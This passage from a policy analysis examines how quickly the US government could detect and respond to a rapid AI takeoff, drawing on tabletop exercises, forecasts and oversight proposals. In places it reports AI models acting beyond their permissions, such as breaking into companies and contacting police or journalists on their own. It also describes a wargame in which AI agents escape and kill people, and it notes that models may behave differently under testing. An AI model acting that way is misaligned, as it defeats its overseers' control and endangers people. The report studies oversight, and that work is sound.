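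In the second half, every group wanted to attack the AI agents and cooperate with other countries, including China. The proposed attacks ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Players in two runs disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous robots. Some were open to the idea, but others feared that people would wreck machines the country needed for its recovery.

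Many players thought that by this point, after an agent had escaped and killed people, it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They also noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, and that the government would need information from whoever owned the affected networks. Officials would therefore depend on private firms to tell them what the agent was doing.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a less violent crisis. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already built AGI and asks the government for support.

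The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

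Players also often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations. Some of them took AGI very seriously and wanted to build it faster, so officials who recognise how powerful AI has become may not try to slow it down, although people sometimes assume they will. If an early warning led the government to speed up development, it could leave less time for other measures.

The exercises RAND reported on in 2026 raise similar problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In the European exercises, officials lacked agreed criteria for when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time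 debating what they were facing instead of responding.

### Lessons from a longer game

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about the whole race to build extremely powerful AI, so it shows how players behave over many simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

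Players usually form two government teams and two technology company teams. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, and it can keep some of these choices secret. Teams commit to their moves before seeing what the others have done, and a facilitator then decides what happens.

In most games, AI advanced faster than the government teams could plan for, and they mostly made policy in response to problems that had already appeared. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes turned to other goals in later turns. Elections could also reverse American policy. When a race led to negotiations near the end of a game, the teams usually failed to find terms that satisfied both countries, and when they did sign an agreement, they often broke it.

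Teams also often used underhanded tactics in secret while claiming in public to play fair. For example, a company team might sign a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then carry on secretly. Officials might therefore want to check what companies tell them, although the players' behaviour doesn't show how often real companies would deceive the government, because players have less to lose from lying than executives do.

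The game is weak evidence that governments are slow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they limited governments to two policy actions per turn. The facilitators helped design the game and wrote the study, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Few of the players seem to have been government officials, since most groups came from universities, think tanks, companies and training courses. It is more informative that most government teams failed to get ahead of the companies, even though the rules allowed them to and many players knew a lot about AI.

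### What can a two-hour exercise show about speed?

None of these exercises measured how long a real response would take. The script for the robot scenario set the discovery that AI agents were responsible one week after the attack. Players didn't have to investigate, because a briefer told them who was responsible. Everyone who needed to take part was already in the room, and the facilitators had prepared options for them to discuss. In a real crisis, a junior official might spend weeks trying to get such a meeting.

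The exercises also leave out much of what delayed the government in 2026. RAND's players could discuss a crisis and agree on some advice within two hours, whereas the White House took 56 days to issue an order after Mythos Preview. Players have no existing policy to reverse, no technology executives objecting overnight, and no need to defend their decisions in court or to voters.

In some ways, though, the exercises could make the government look less capable than it is. Players had no time to prepare and no real staff to consult, and two-thirds of those in the robot scenario weren't current or former officials. The government may have secret tools for tracing cyberattacks or shutting down networks that most players had never heard of.

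Exercises are better at showing what officials would need but lack. All four groups in the robot scenario wanted a way to shut down particular systems. The groups had very different members, so the missing capability is unlikely to reflect one group's ignorance. The exercises also show that people can hear the same briefing, accept that the danger is real and still recommend opposite policies. More time to talk might not resolve these disagreements, because they come from different beliefs about China and AI.

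Officials can find a gap in an exercise and still fail to fix it before a real emergency. They rehearsed for a hurricane in New Orleans a year before Katrina, but still didn't have enough buses when Katrina hit. Smith and colleagues planned to run the robot scenario again with some of the missing tools, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. That could show which tools would change the players' advice, but not how long agencies would take to build them or how well they would work in a real attack.

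## Is the obstacle slowness or a decision not to act?

Players in a tabletop exercise have to respond to the crisis, but real officials can also decide to leave AI companies alone. President Trump made clear in 2026 that he didn't want to hold those companies back. The government may have been slow because it couldn't move faster or because its leaders didn't want to intervene, and making agencies faster would help only in the first case.

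### What each explanation predicts

| | If the government can't move fast enough | If its leaders don't want to intervene | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of delays | Mostly after the president decides | Mostly before the president decides | 56 days to sign the June order and 70 to agree on the accord, then about 60 to design the testing framework |
| Existing powers | Officials use them quickly | Officials leave them unused | Commerce restricted Fable 5 within three days, but the White House only monitored the Hugging Face breach at first |
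| Type of measure | Binding but late | Voluntary | Testing, the accord and the October practices are all voluntary |
| Programmes that leaders want | Also late | On time | The Tech Force had hired 10 of its planned 1,000 people by June |

The record is mixed but fits reluctance better than slowness. The administration mostly announced voluntary measures, and its agencies roughly kept to the schedule. If it had wanted strict rules but been too slow to write them, it would probably have announced some and then missed its deadlines. The Tech Force is the best evidence for slowness, because the administration wanted it to succeed.

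The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The following March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". If officials had wanted strict rules and only lacked the staff to write them, they could have let states regulate in the meantime. Supporters of a single standard argue, however, that conflicting state rules are hard for companies to follow.

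*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, involving chip exports. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of smuggling restricted chips to China, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset. Commerce restricted exports to the company 25 days later. In the meantime, it issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. Commerce had the same powers before the scandal, so the earlier delay was probably due more to a lack of political pressure than to a lack of capacity.

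### Will the government take over?

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects any government reluctance to act to disappear as AI becomes more powerful. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted some form of government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He argues that startups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole control of what would be the most powerful military weapon. Competition could also push companies to race ahead when they should stop to check that their systems are safe. He thinks only a government could win the race against authoritarian countries and then keep the technology from spreading.

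Aschenbrenner thinks the government's relationship with the leading AI companies could resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing, and he doesn't necessarily expect nationalisation. The companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

He agrees that the government is slow, but expects it to mobilise anyway, as it did in the spring of 2020. In late February, few people in authority took the coronavirus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. He also points to the slow start of the Manhattan Project, and predicts that the government's response to AI will be "incredibly late and hamfisted".

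The comparison with 2020 is only partly convincing. The government already knew how to send out money, so Congress could get quick results by approving a lot of it. Money alone couldn't produce a working coronavirus test, and a government AI project would be more like developing that test than sending out money.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy for numerical estimates about such a project. Their report, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes the three-hour online workshop. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and two major AI companies.

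Participants assumed that by the end of 2035, someone in the United States would build AI that makes research on new algorithms ten times as fast. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first such system. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

| Type of government-led project | Average estimate |
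|---|---|
| A group of laboratories that the government coordinates | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| One government laboratory | 4% |
| A company that the government nationalises partway through | 4% |
| A company that the government legally compels to build the system | 3% |
| Any of these | 34% |

The policy experts gave an average estimate of 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Participants were very unsure of their answers, with an average 90 percent confidence interval from 11 to 61 percent. On a somewhat different question, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI".

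The workshop participants saw data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the AI breakthroughs. A statistical tool based on these data gives a 59 percent chance of a government-led project when it weights all five groups of innovations equally. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of the data, but most final estimates stayed close to the initial ones.

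Participants were also divided over the cause of government inaction. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because of pro-market principles or a lack of in-house expertise. Four thought the government would be too slow if the system arrived within several years. Three others expected officials to take an interest only after a company had built it. (One person could give several reasons.)

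Workshop participants gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner opinion article, wrongly claims that the workshop confirmed that a second Manhattan Project wasn't feasible. The remaining 66 percent includes futures in which the government regulates AI strictly. For example, a president who could halt any training run but left the finished model with the company would not count as leading a project. So the workshop didn't estimate how likely the government is to intervene in some way.

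### How these forecasts look at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast covers another two years, and part of it has already come true. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking important systems on its own, and a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. AI models have since broken into several companies, and the heads of leading developers have asked for more government oversight. But the administration has responded by encouraging companies to regulate themselves, and has not announced the kind of project he described.

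Aschenbrenner also thought that the discovery of Chinese spying on AI companies might trigger the project. Members of both parties in Congress have pushed for tighter chip controls, as he might have expected. Those controls concern chips, so the theft of a leading AI model could still produce a different reaction.

Nobody can score the workshop's 34 percent forecast until the system exists or 2035 ends. But if a company builds the system by 2028, 34 percent now looks too high, because the government would have to start a project and catch up in about two years. If the system is built later, there would be time for another president to take a different view.

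### The case for restraint

People who favour restraint don't see it as a failure to act. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has said, "The risk of not being first is high." According to Townhall (2026), a conservative website that supports the administration's approach, he argues that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that staying ahead would put the United States in a better position to deal with AI's risks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, likewise argues that rules would slow American companies in their race with Chinese ones.

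Townhall also argues that agencies should use existing laws against actual harms instead of building a new bureaucracy around hypothetical ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is already investigating AI companies over incidents in which their models acted without permission. Townhall distrusts large AI companies that ask for regulation because of the risk that they will shape the rules to suit themselves, which is known as regulatory capture. For example, an expensive audit that OpenAI could easily afford might put a small competitor out of business.

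The race with China is a good reason to avoid rules that cause long delays and add little safety. It is a weaker reason not to prepare for a loss of control, because a lead over China wouldn't protect Americans from an American model that had escaped. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, but the largest companies could still influence the audit standards.

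Relying on existing laws until someone suffers harm is much riskier in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. But supporters of restraint could reply that a government slow to correct its mistakes should be careful about making rules. The Commerce Department needed a year to fix its first chip export rule, and a similar mistake in an AI safety rule could hold back useful work for just as long.

### The critics' case

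Critics from both parties blame Trump's ties to the technology industry. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, complains of "too cozy a relationship" between AI companies and staff in the White House and national security agencies. Bannon generally wants a smaller federal bureaucracy, but he thinks AI needs at least a basic regulatory system. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, says Trump has done little because he believes the billionaires who own AI companies are on his side.

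Technology companies and their executives gave over $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee allied with him, according to The Korea Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, and its two founders have given the committee $12 million since Trump's second inauguration. Trump also brought in people from the industry, including Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who have both since left, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser.

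The clearest example of influence is Sacks's role in the June order. Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Some in the industry wanted to cut the draft's 90-day testing period to 14 days, and the final order allows 30. The Brennan Center, citing media reports, says Sacks dropped his opposition after that change. He had left his White House job in March but was still advising the administration from outside.

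But Sacks didn't get everything he wanted. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist who used to be Vice President Vance's lawyer, argues in a BGR analysis (2026) that Sacks won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". The government still decides which models the order covers, and companies still fear that the voluntary scheme will become mandatory.

The donations are weak evidence about motives, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. Trump also has his own reasons to protect the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he considers the industry critical for global competition and an engine for the stock market. Sacks's intervention is better evidence, since Trump reportedly held back a specific order after Sacks objected and then signed a weaker one. But the objection explains only the 12 days of delay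 and the shorter testing period. It doesn't explain why the order was voluntary, because the May draft was voluntary too.

### What Congress can do after the elections

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026), but few made much progress. The FRONTIER Act started as a bipartisan draft in June. A safety group immediately complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

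The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power would therefore cover unreleased models.

The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it. Her version would keep stricter state laws in force and require companies to disclose and audit AI systems that help build new ones. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public.

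Two less ambitious efforts got further in November, though neither would let the government halt a training run. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits and the cost of powering data centres, but the bill still needed a final vote. House leaders of both parties also supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill.

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, the new majorities are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every Senate Democrat supported an AI bill, they would still need four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Unless that many Republicans break with Trump, a new AI law will need his signature.

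Observers disagree about how likely Trump is to sign an AI law. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, suspects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks the election losses could lead Trump to change advisers, and that AI companies will soften their opposition. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicts conflict with the White House and suggests that debate in Congress is likely to stall.

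Polls give some support to both views. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in October, fewer than 1 percent had told pollsters that AI and data centres were the most important factor. Members of Congress therefore have a reason to do something about AI, but most of them probably won't lose their seats over the details.

Democrats also disagree about those details. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state laws. House leaders have considered a special AI committee, but some incoming committee chairs oppose it because they would lose some of their authority. Hashim's timetable therefore looks optimistic, especially since Congress went more than a year without agreeing on a long renewal of a popular cybersecurity law.

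From January, the new majority's Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for testimony or documents, without the president's approval. They could ask AI companies how much their models are speeding up research, to help the government detect a takeoff. But a subpoena can't stop a training run, and a company might fight it in court.

### How reluctance makes the government slower

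The 2026 delays came more from reluctance than from slowness, but the two problems make each other worse. When leaders don't want to intervene, agencies have little reason to hire inspectors, write rules or practise a shutdown. If the leaders later change their minds, they have to wait for this work to be done.

Hiring and vetting 50 inspectors takes about 249 days through the ordinary process. If the administration had started on 29 July 2026, when Trump said he was looking at controls, the inspectors would have been ready on 4 April 2027. If it waits for the Super Intelligence Force's report on 12 February, they will be ready on 19 October. The inspectors would still need a legal right to enter the companies, but the administration could have hired them without deciding whether to use them.

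Earlier staff cuts also make the agencies slower to carry out decisions. The Brennan Center points out that the June order doesn't explain how a smaller CISA would find the staff to do the testing.

Even if Trump signed a law in April 2027, the ordinary process for writing a major rule would take until about September 2028. He would then have only a few months left in office, and his successor could choose not to enforce the rule. States may not be able to fill the gap, because the original FRONTIER Act would block some of their AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

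Slowness can also make leaders more reluctant to act. A president who asks for options after an incident may hear that a binding rule would take more than a year, that the testing centre has little money, and that six companies would sign an accord within weeks. Even a president who wanted strict controls might choose the accord. It is therefore hard to tell from the 2026 record how much Trump would have done if his agencies had been ready.

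## Could preparation or slower AI development give the government enough time?

A president who asks for options after an alarming test result would get better ones if agencies had prepared them in advance. Preparation shortens the government's reaction time, and slowing AI development gives it more time to react. Most of the proposals for doing either come from think tanks and AI safety groups, and nobody has tried them in a real takeoff.

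### Getting the warning sooner

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that people who notice a model can do something dangerous, such as a company's staff or government testers, report it to a new office in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The office would sort the reports and send each one to the agency best placed to act.

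For example, a company might discover that an unfinished model can break into simulated computer systems on its own. The office would pass the company's report to CISA, which would check it. CISA could then arrange for power companies and other operators to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals had anything similar.

Congress would require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Federation budgets $8 million a year for the office to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At first, most would come from five to ten companies.

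A 72-hour legal deadline would save nine days compared with the 12 that OpenAI took to disclose the Hugging Face breach. It could save far more time when AI speeds up a company's own research, which no federal rule currently requires anyone to report, but Congress would have to make clear that the deadline covers such speed-ups. The Federation compares the first version of its system to a fire alarm, better at catching sudden jumps than gradual improvement, so it might not detect a takeoff that began gradually.

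False alarms could also be a problem. If the office wrongly treated 1 percent of reports as emergencies, it would raise between one and ten false alarms a year, and senior officials might stop coming to the meetings.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. CNAS says Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact police or journalists about a user's misconduct. Later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same, but Anthropic's openness had made its own model look worse. Another developer's lawyers reportedly advised the company not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of the legal risk.

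Employees could warn officials when their company doesn't. In the emergency scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, several employees are worried, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends regular government interviews with developers' staff and a hotline whose operators can recognize an AI emergency. Both would be cheap. CNAS also wants Congress to protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. Members of both parties introduced a bill to do this in May 2025, but it hadn't advanced by that November.

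Wasil and colleagues go further and propose stationing auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor who watched the research every day might notice it speeding up before the company wrote a report. In September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Altman pledged to do the same.

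These evaluators would help the government only if they were free to talk to it and didn't depend on the company for their next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

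Government testers already see some models early. NIST announced in May 2026 that Commerce's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often switch off safeguards for these tests. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested Claude Fable 5 in the days before the government restricted it, and its results had little influence on the decision. The president's advisers and several business leaders competed to sway him. Neither the government nor the companies have to act on the centre's findings, so earlier detection could just mean a longer wait for a decision.

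### Deciding before the crisis

Officials can make part of the decision in advance by agreeing on triggers, meaning test results or events that set off a planned response. Wasil and colleagues recommended this in 2024, along with regular drills. For example, officials could agree that if AI tripled a company's research speed, the president's security advisers would meet within a day. A fivefold speed-up could lead to a temporary halt while government testers checked the result.

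In 2026 the White House needed about two months for such decisions. Officials could reduce this to a few days by agreeing in advance on a threshold and on what should happen when a company crosses it. They would then only have to confirm that a company had crossed it.

A RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, so a dangerous model might not trigger a response.

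A trigger set too high also wastes time. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month takeoff, a fivefold trigger would leave about two months. A twofold trigger would leave more than six, but a temporary spurt could set it off. Officials could therefore tie small, reversible steps, such as sending in testers, to the low trigger and reserve a halt for the high one.

CNAS proposes playbooks that match each danger with the government's existing powers and list the officials who must be told about it. A permanent working group on AI and national security would write and update them. CNAS models the group on the government's Cyber Response Group, which meets regularly and can settle disagreements before an emergency. But playbooks go out of date. The national plan for responding to cyberattacks went eight years without a substantial revision after 2016.

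They can also rely on a legal power that has expired. The main parts of the Defense Production Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress still hadn't renewed them a month later. The Act was back in force by the following summer, but an emergency during the lapse would have left officials without their best legal basis for inspecting an AI company.

Congress could prepare as well. The CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories, took over a year to pass, but the CARES Act, the main economic rescue law of the pandemic, went from the start of negotiations to the president's signature in slightly over a week. CNAS wants the working group to brief Congress every quarter so that members already understand the problem when they need to act that fast. Drafting a bill in advance would also help, but members would find it harder to agree on a law restricting a powerful industry than on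 the CARES Act, which mostly gave out money.

### People and equipment on standby

O'Brien and colleagues propose a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of outside experts who would get security clearances in advance so that agencies could call them up when a crisis began. They also suggest "zero-hour" contracts, which an agency signs ahead of time and activates when it needs help. A reserve may not need a new law, because, as Marsh points out, the Defense Production Act already provides for a reserve of outside executives, which the government could use for AI talent.

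A reserve of vetted inspectors would by itself save only 15 days on the emergency route for sending 50 inspectors into AI companies. Hiring and vetting take 45 days on that route, but setting up secure computers happens at the same time and takes 30 days, so the inspectors would still have to wait for their computers. If the computers were ready too, only the seven days of legal work would remain.

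The reserve might also be hardest to call up when the government needed it most. Many of its members would work for AI companies, which would want to keep them during a takeoff. University experts would be easier to call up and have fewer conflicts of interest, but they would need regular access to the newest models to stay current. Marsh adds that officials might pick only people who share their views on AI, which would leave the government with worse advice.

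A reserve also needs permanent staff who know what to ask of it. CNAS groups its recommendations into three capacities, which roughly correspond to the parts of the reaction-time test: situational awareness (detection), policy agility (decision and legal authority) and incident response (execution). Commerce's testing centre would provide much of the situational awareness, so CNAS and the think tank IFP have both estimated what it would cost to run the centre properly.

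| Version of the centre | Cost per year | What the money would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10 million | Testing at today's scale |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| CNAS's proposal | $59.2 million | 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing |
| IFP's equipped version | $84 million | Everything the AI Action Plan asks the centre to do on AI readiness |

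IFP's figure of $15 million for the centre's current funding includes a loan from a government technology fund. The president's 2027 budget request, prepared before Mythos Preview came out, included $27 million for the centre, close to the cost of IFP's limited version. Even the most expensive version would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet.

Officials might not have to wait for Congress to give the centre more money. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of the $1.1 billion account for NIST's laboratories is flexible, so Commerce could move some of it to the centre. That would take money from other research, and the centre would still have to recruit staff. CNAS noted in 2025 that the best-paid role in the relevant part of NIST's budget paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered between $200,000 and $370,000 plus shares for similar work.

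The government should also learn from incidents faster than it does now. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, took until April 2024 to publish its findings on a May 2023 breach of Microsoft's systems. Its members worked part-time and had no power to demand documents, and the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. CNAS proposes a full-time AI incident board with subpoena power. But even an investigation half as long as the Microsoft one would outlast a three-month takeoff, so the board would help most if smaller incidents happened well before the takeoff.

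### Should officials use more AI themselves?

AI could speed up every step of the government's response. It could read incident reports, draft legal orders, check whether companies are obeying export rules and help test new models. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that a government that fails to adopt AI will be unable to oversee companies that use it for nearly everything.

Her evidence from early 2025 suggests the government was already behind. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, leaving little for civilian agencies. She expects the gap to grow, because organisations that use AI well get better at using it, and because the same delay leaves an agency further behind as AI progress accelerates. Models that are a year old have about a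 third of the time horizon of the newest ones if time horizons double every seven months, and an eighth if they double every four months.

But adopting AI hastily could make the government less able to respond. An agency that relied on a company's model to inspect that company might miss whatever the model was built or had learned to hide. A halt could also disable tools that officials needed to manage the crisis. Vaintrob recommends backup systems and staff who can take over if automated systems fail.

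Government adoption of AI could also bring the danger sooner, because government purchases would encourage more investment in AI, and other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Vaintrob thinks waiting is also risky, since frightened officials might later rush to install powerful systems without testing them. She therefore favours gradual adoption, with simpler purchasing rules and better testing for risky uses.

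The government has started to move in this direction. In March 2026 the General Services Administration and Commerce's testing centre agreed to evaluate AI tools before agencies use them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. This should make adoption safer, but it also gives a small testing centre more work.

### Slowing AI down

Calls to slow AI development intensified in 2026. An open letter in July argued for controlling the pace of development, and Amodei says he aims to gain "an extra year or two".

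How much extra time would help depends on when it comes and how officials use it. An extra year before takeoff would be enough to hire and vet 50 permanent inspectors, but not to write an ordinary major rule. Two years would be enough for both. If officials did nothing with the time, they would be just as unprepared when takeoff came. Extra time during takeoff would be more useful, because even an unprepared government would have longer to notice and respond.

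The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer slowdown. In this scenario, which the group recommends and calls Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. By the reaction-time test, a decade would give even a slow government enough time to pass laws, see how they worked and correct them.

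Each country would need to know that the other wasn't cheating. Marsh suggests starting with a modest deal in which the United States and China are open about their AI progress and check each other's large data centres. He also wants a registry recording where advanced chips are and who owns them. The US government could begin compiling the American part using its power to demand information. He warns that waiting makes a deal harder to verify, since there will be more chips to find and China will make more of its own.

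Without an international agreement, the United States could follow what the group calls Plan B. It would build a lead of at least a year over its competitors, then use that lead to slow AI development and do safety research. The size of the lead would limit how long the slowdown could last. Plan B also involves sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate, such as Chinese ones, and Marsh fears that China would respond with force. He considers the remaining plans the most likely. In those, companies decide how fast to go, with little government involvement.

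*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. It acknowledges that governments won't adopt such a treaty soon and sets out stages for building up to it.

A negotiated slowdown is meant to give governments more time, but negotiating one would require them to act fast. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for full automation of AI research. If he is right, the two governments have about two years from December 2026 to agree on terms, count their chips and train inspectors. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention on helping each other in such emergencies.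 But it didn't require either country to shut down a reactor or let the other inspect its most valuable technology.

Companies could slow down sooner by agreeing among themselves, but any company could leave the agreement, and one that refused to join could use the time to catch up. Competitors who jointly hold back a product may also break antitrust law unless the government exempts them.

Slowing down has drawbacks even if everyone complies. Sick people would wait longer for treatments that advanced AI might help discover, and a government with the power to control the pace of AI could abuse that power. Kokotajlo expects the economy to grow extremely fast even under Plan A, perhaps doubling every year, so he thinks people would still get large benefits. That forecast is very uncertain, and it doesn't address who would decide the maximum safe pace.

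### Which single change would help most?

Suppose officials want to get 50 inspectors into an AI company after takeoff begins. Detection takes an assumed 30 days. The decision takes 60 days, about as long as the White House took for its main responses to Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach. Getting legal authority and carrying out the decision together take 45 days, the figure for the emergency route when agencies work on several steps at once.

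Each scenario in the table changes one assumption: a reporting law cuts detection to three days, agreed triggers cut the decision to five days, or the slowdown adds a year to the takeoff.

| Change | Detection | Decision | Authority and execution | Reaction time | One-year takeoff | Three-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 45 | 135 | 230 days left | 45 days late |
| Reporting within 72 hours | 3 | 60 | 45 | 108 | 257 days left | 18 days late |
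| Agreed triggers | 30 | 5 | 45 | 80 | 285 days left | 10 days left |
| Reserve of experts | 30 | 60 | 30 | 120 | 245 days left | 30 days late |
| Reserve with computers ready | 30 | 60 | 7 | 97 | 268 days left | 7 days late |
| Slowdown of a year | 30 | 60 | 45 | 135 | 595 days left | 320 days left |

In a one-year takeoff, the inspectors would arrive in time even without new preparations, as long as the courts let them in. If a judge blocked the order and Congress took as long to pass a new law as it did with the CHIPS Act, the inspectors would arrive after takeoff had ended. Faster reporting, triggers and a reserve wouldn't prevent that delay. The most useful preparation for a one-year takeoff is therefore a law, passed in advance, that clearly gives officials the power to inspect and halt.

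In a three-month takeoff, agreed triggers are the only preparation in the table that would get the inspectors there in time on its own. The slowdown would leave much more time to spare, but governments would almost certainly have to negotiate it before takeoff began. A court fight would delay the inspectors too long, so triggers would work only if judges accepted the legal authority behind them.

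These results depend on the assumption that detection takes 30 days. If it took 60, inspectors would arrive on day 110 with triggers alone, which is too late. With both triggers and 72-hour reporting, they would arrive on day 53, however long detection takes now. Adding a reserve with its computers ready would move their arrival up to day 15, one day too late for a two-week takeoff.

Triggers are also the easiest of these changes to undo. They save 55 days only if the president follows the plan, and he could decide that a particular warning doesn't count. Congress could make that harder by writing the trigger into law, so that a halt would begin automatically and the president would have to act to end it. An automatic halt would save the most time in a fast takeoff, but a faulty test result would also set off an expensive and unnecessary halt.
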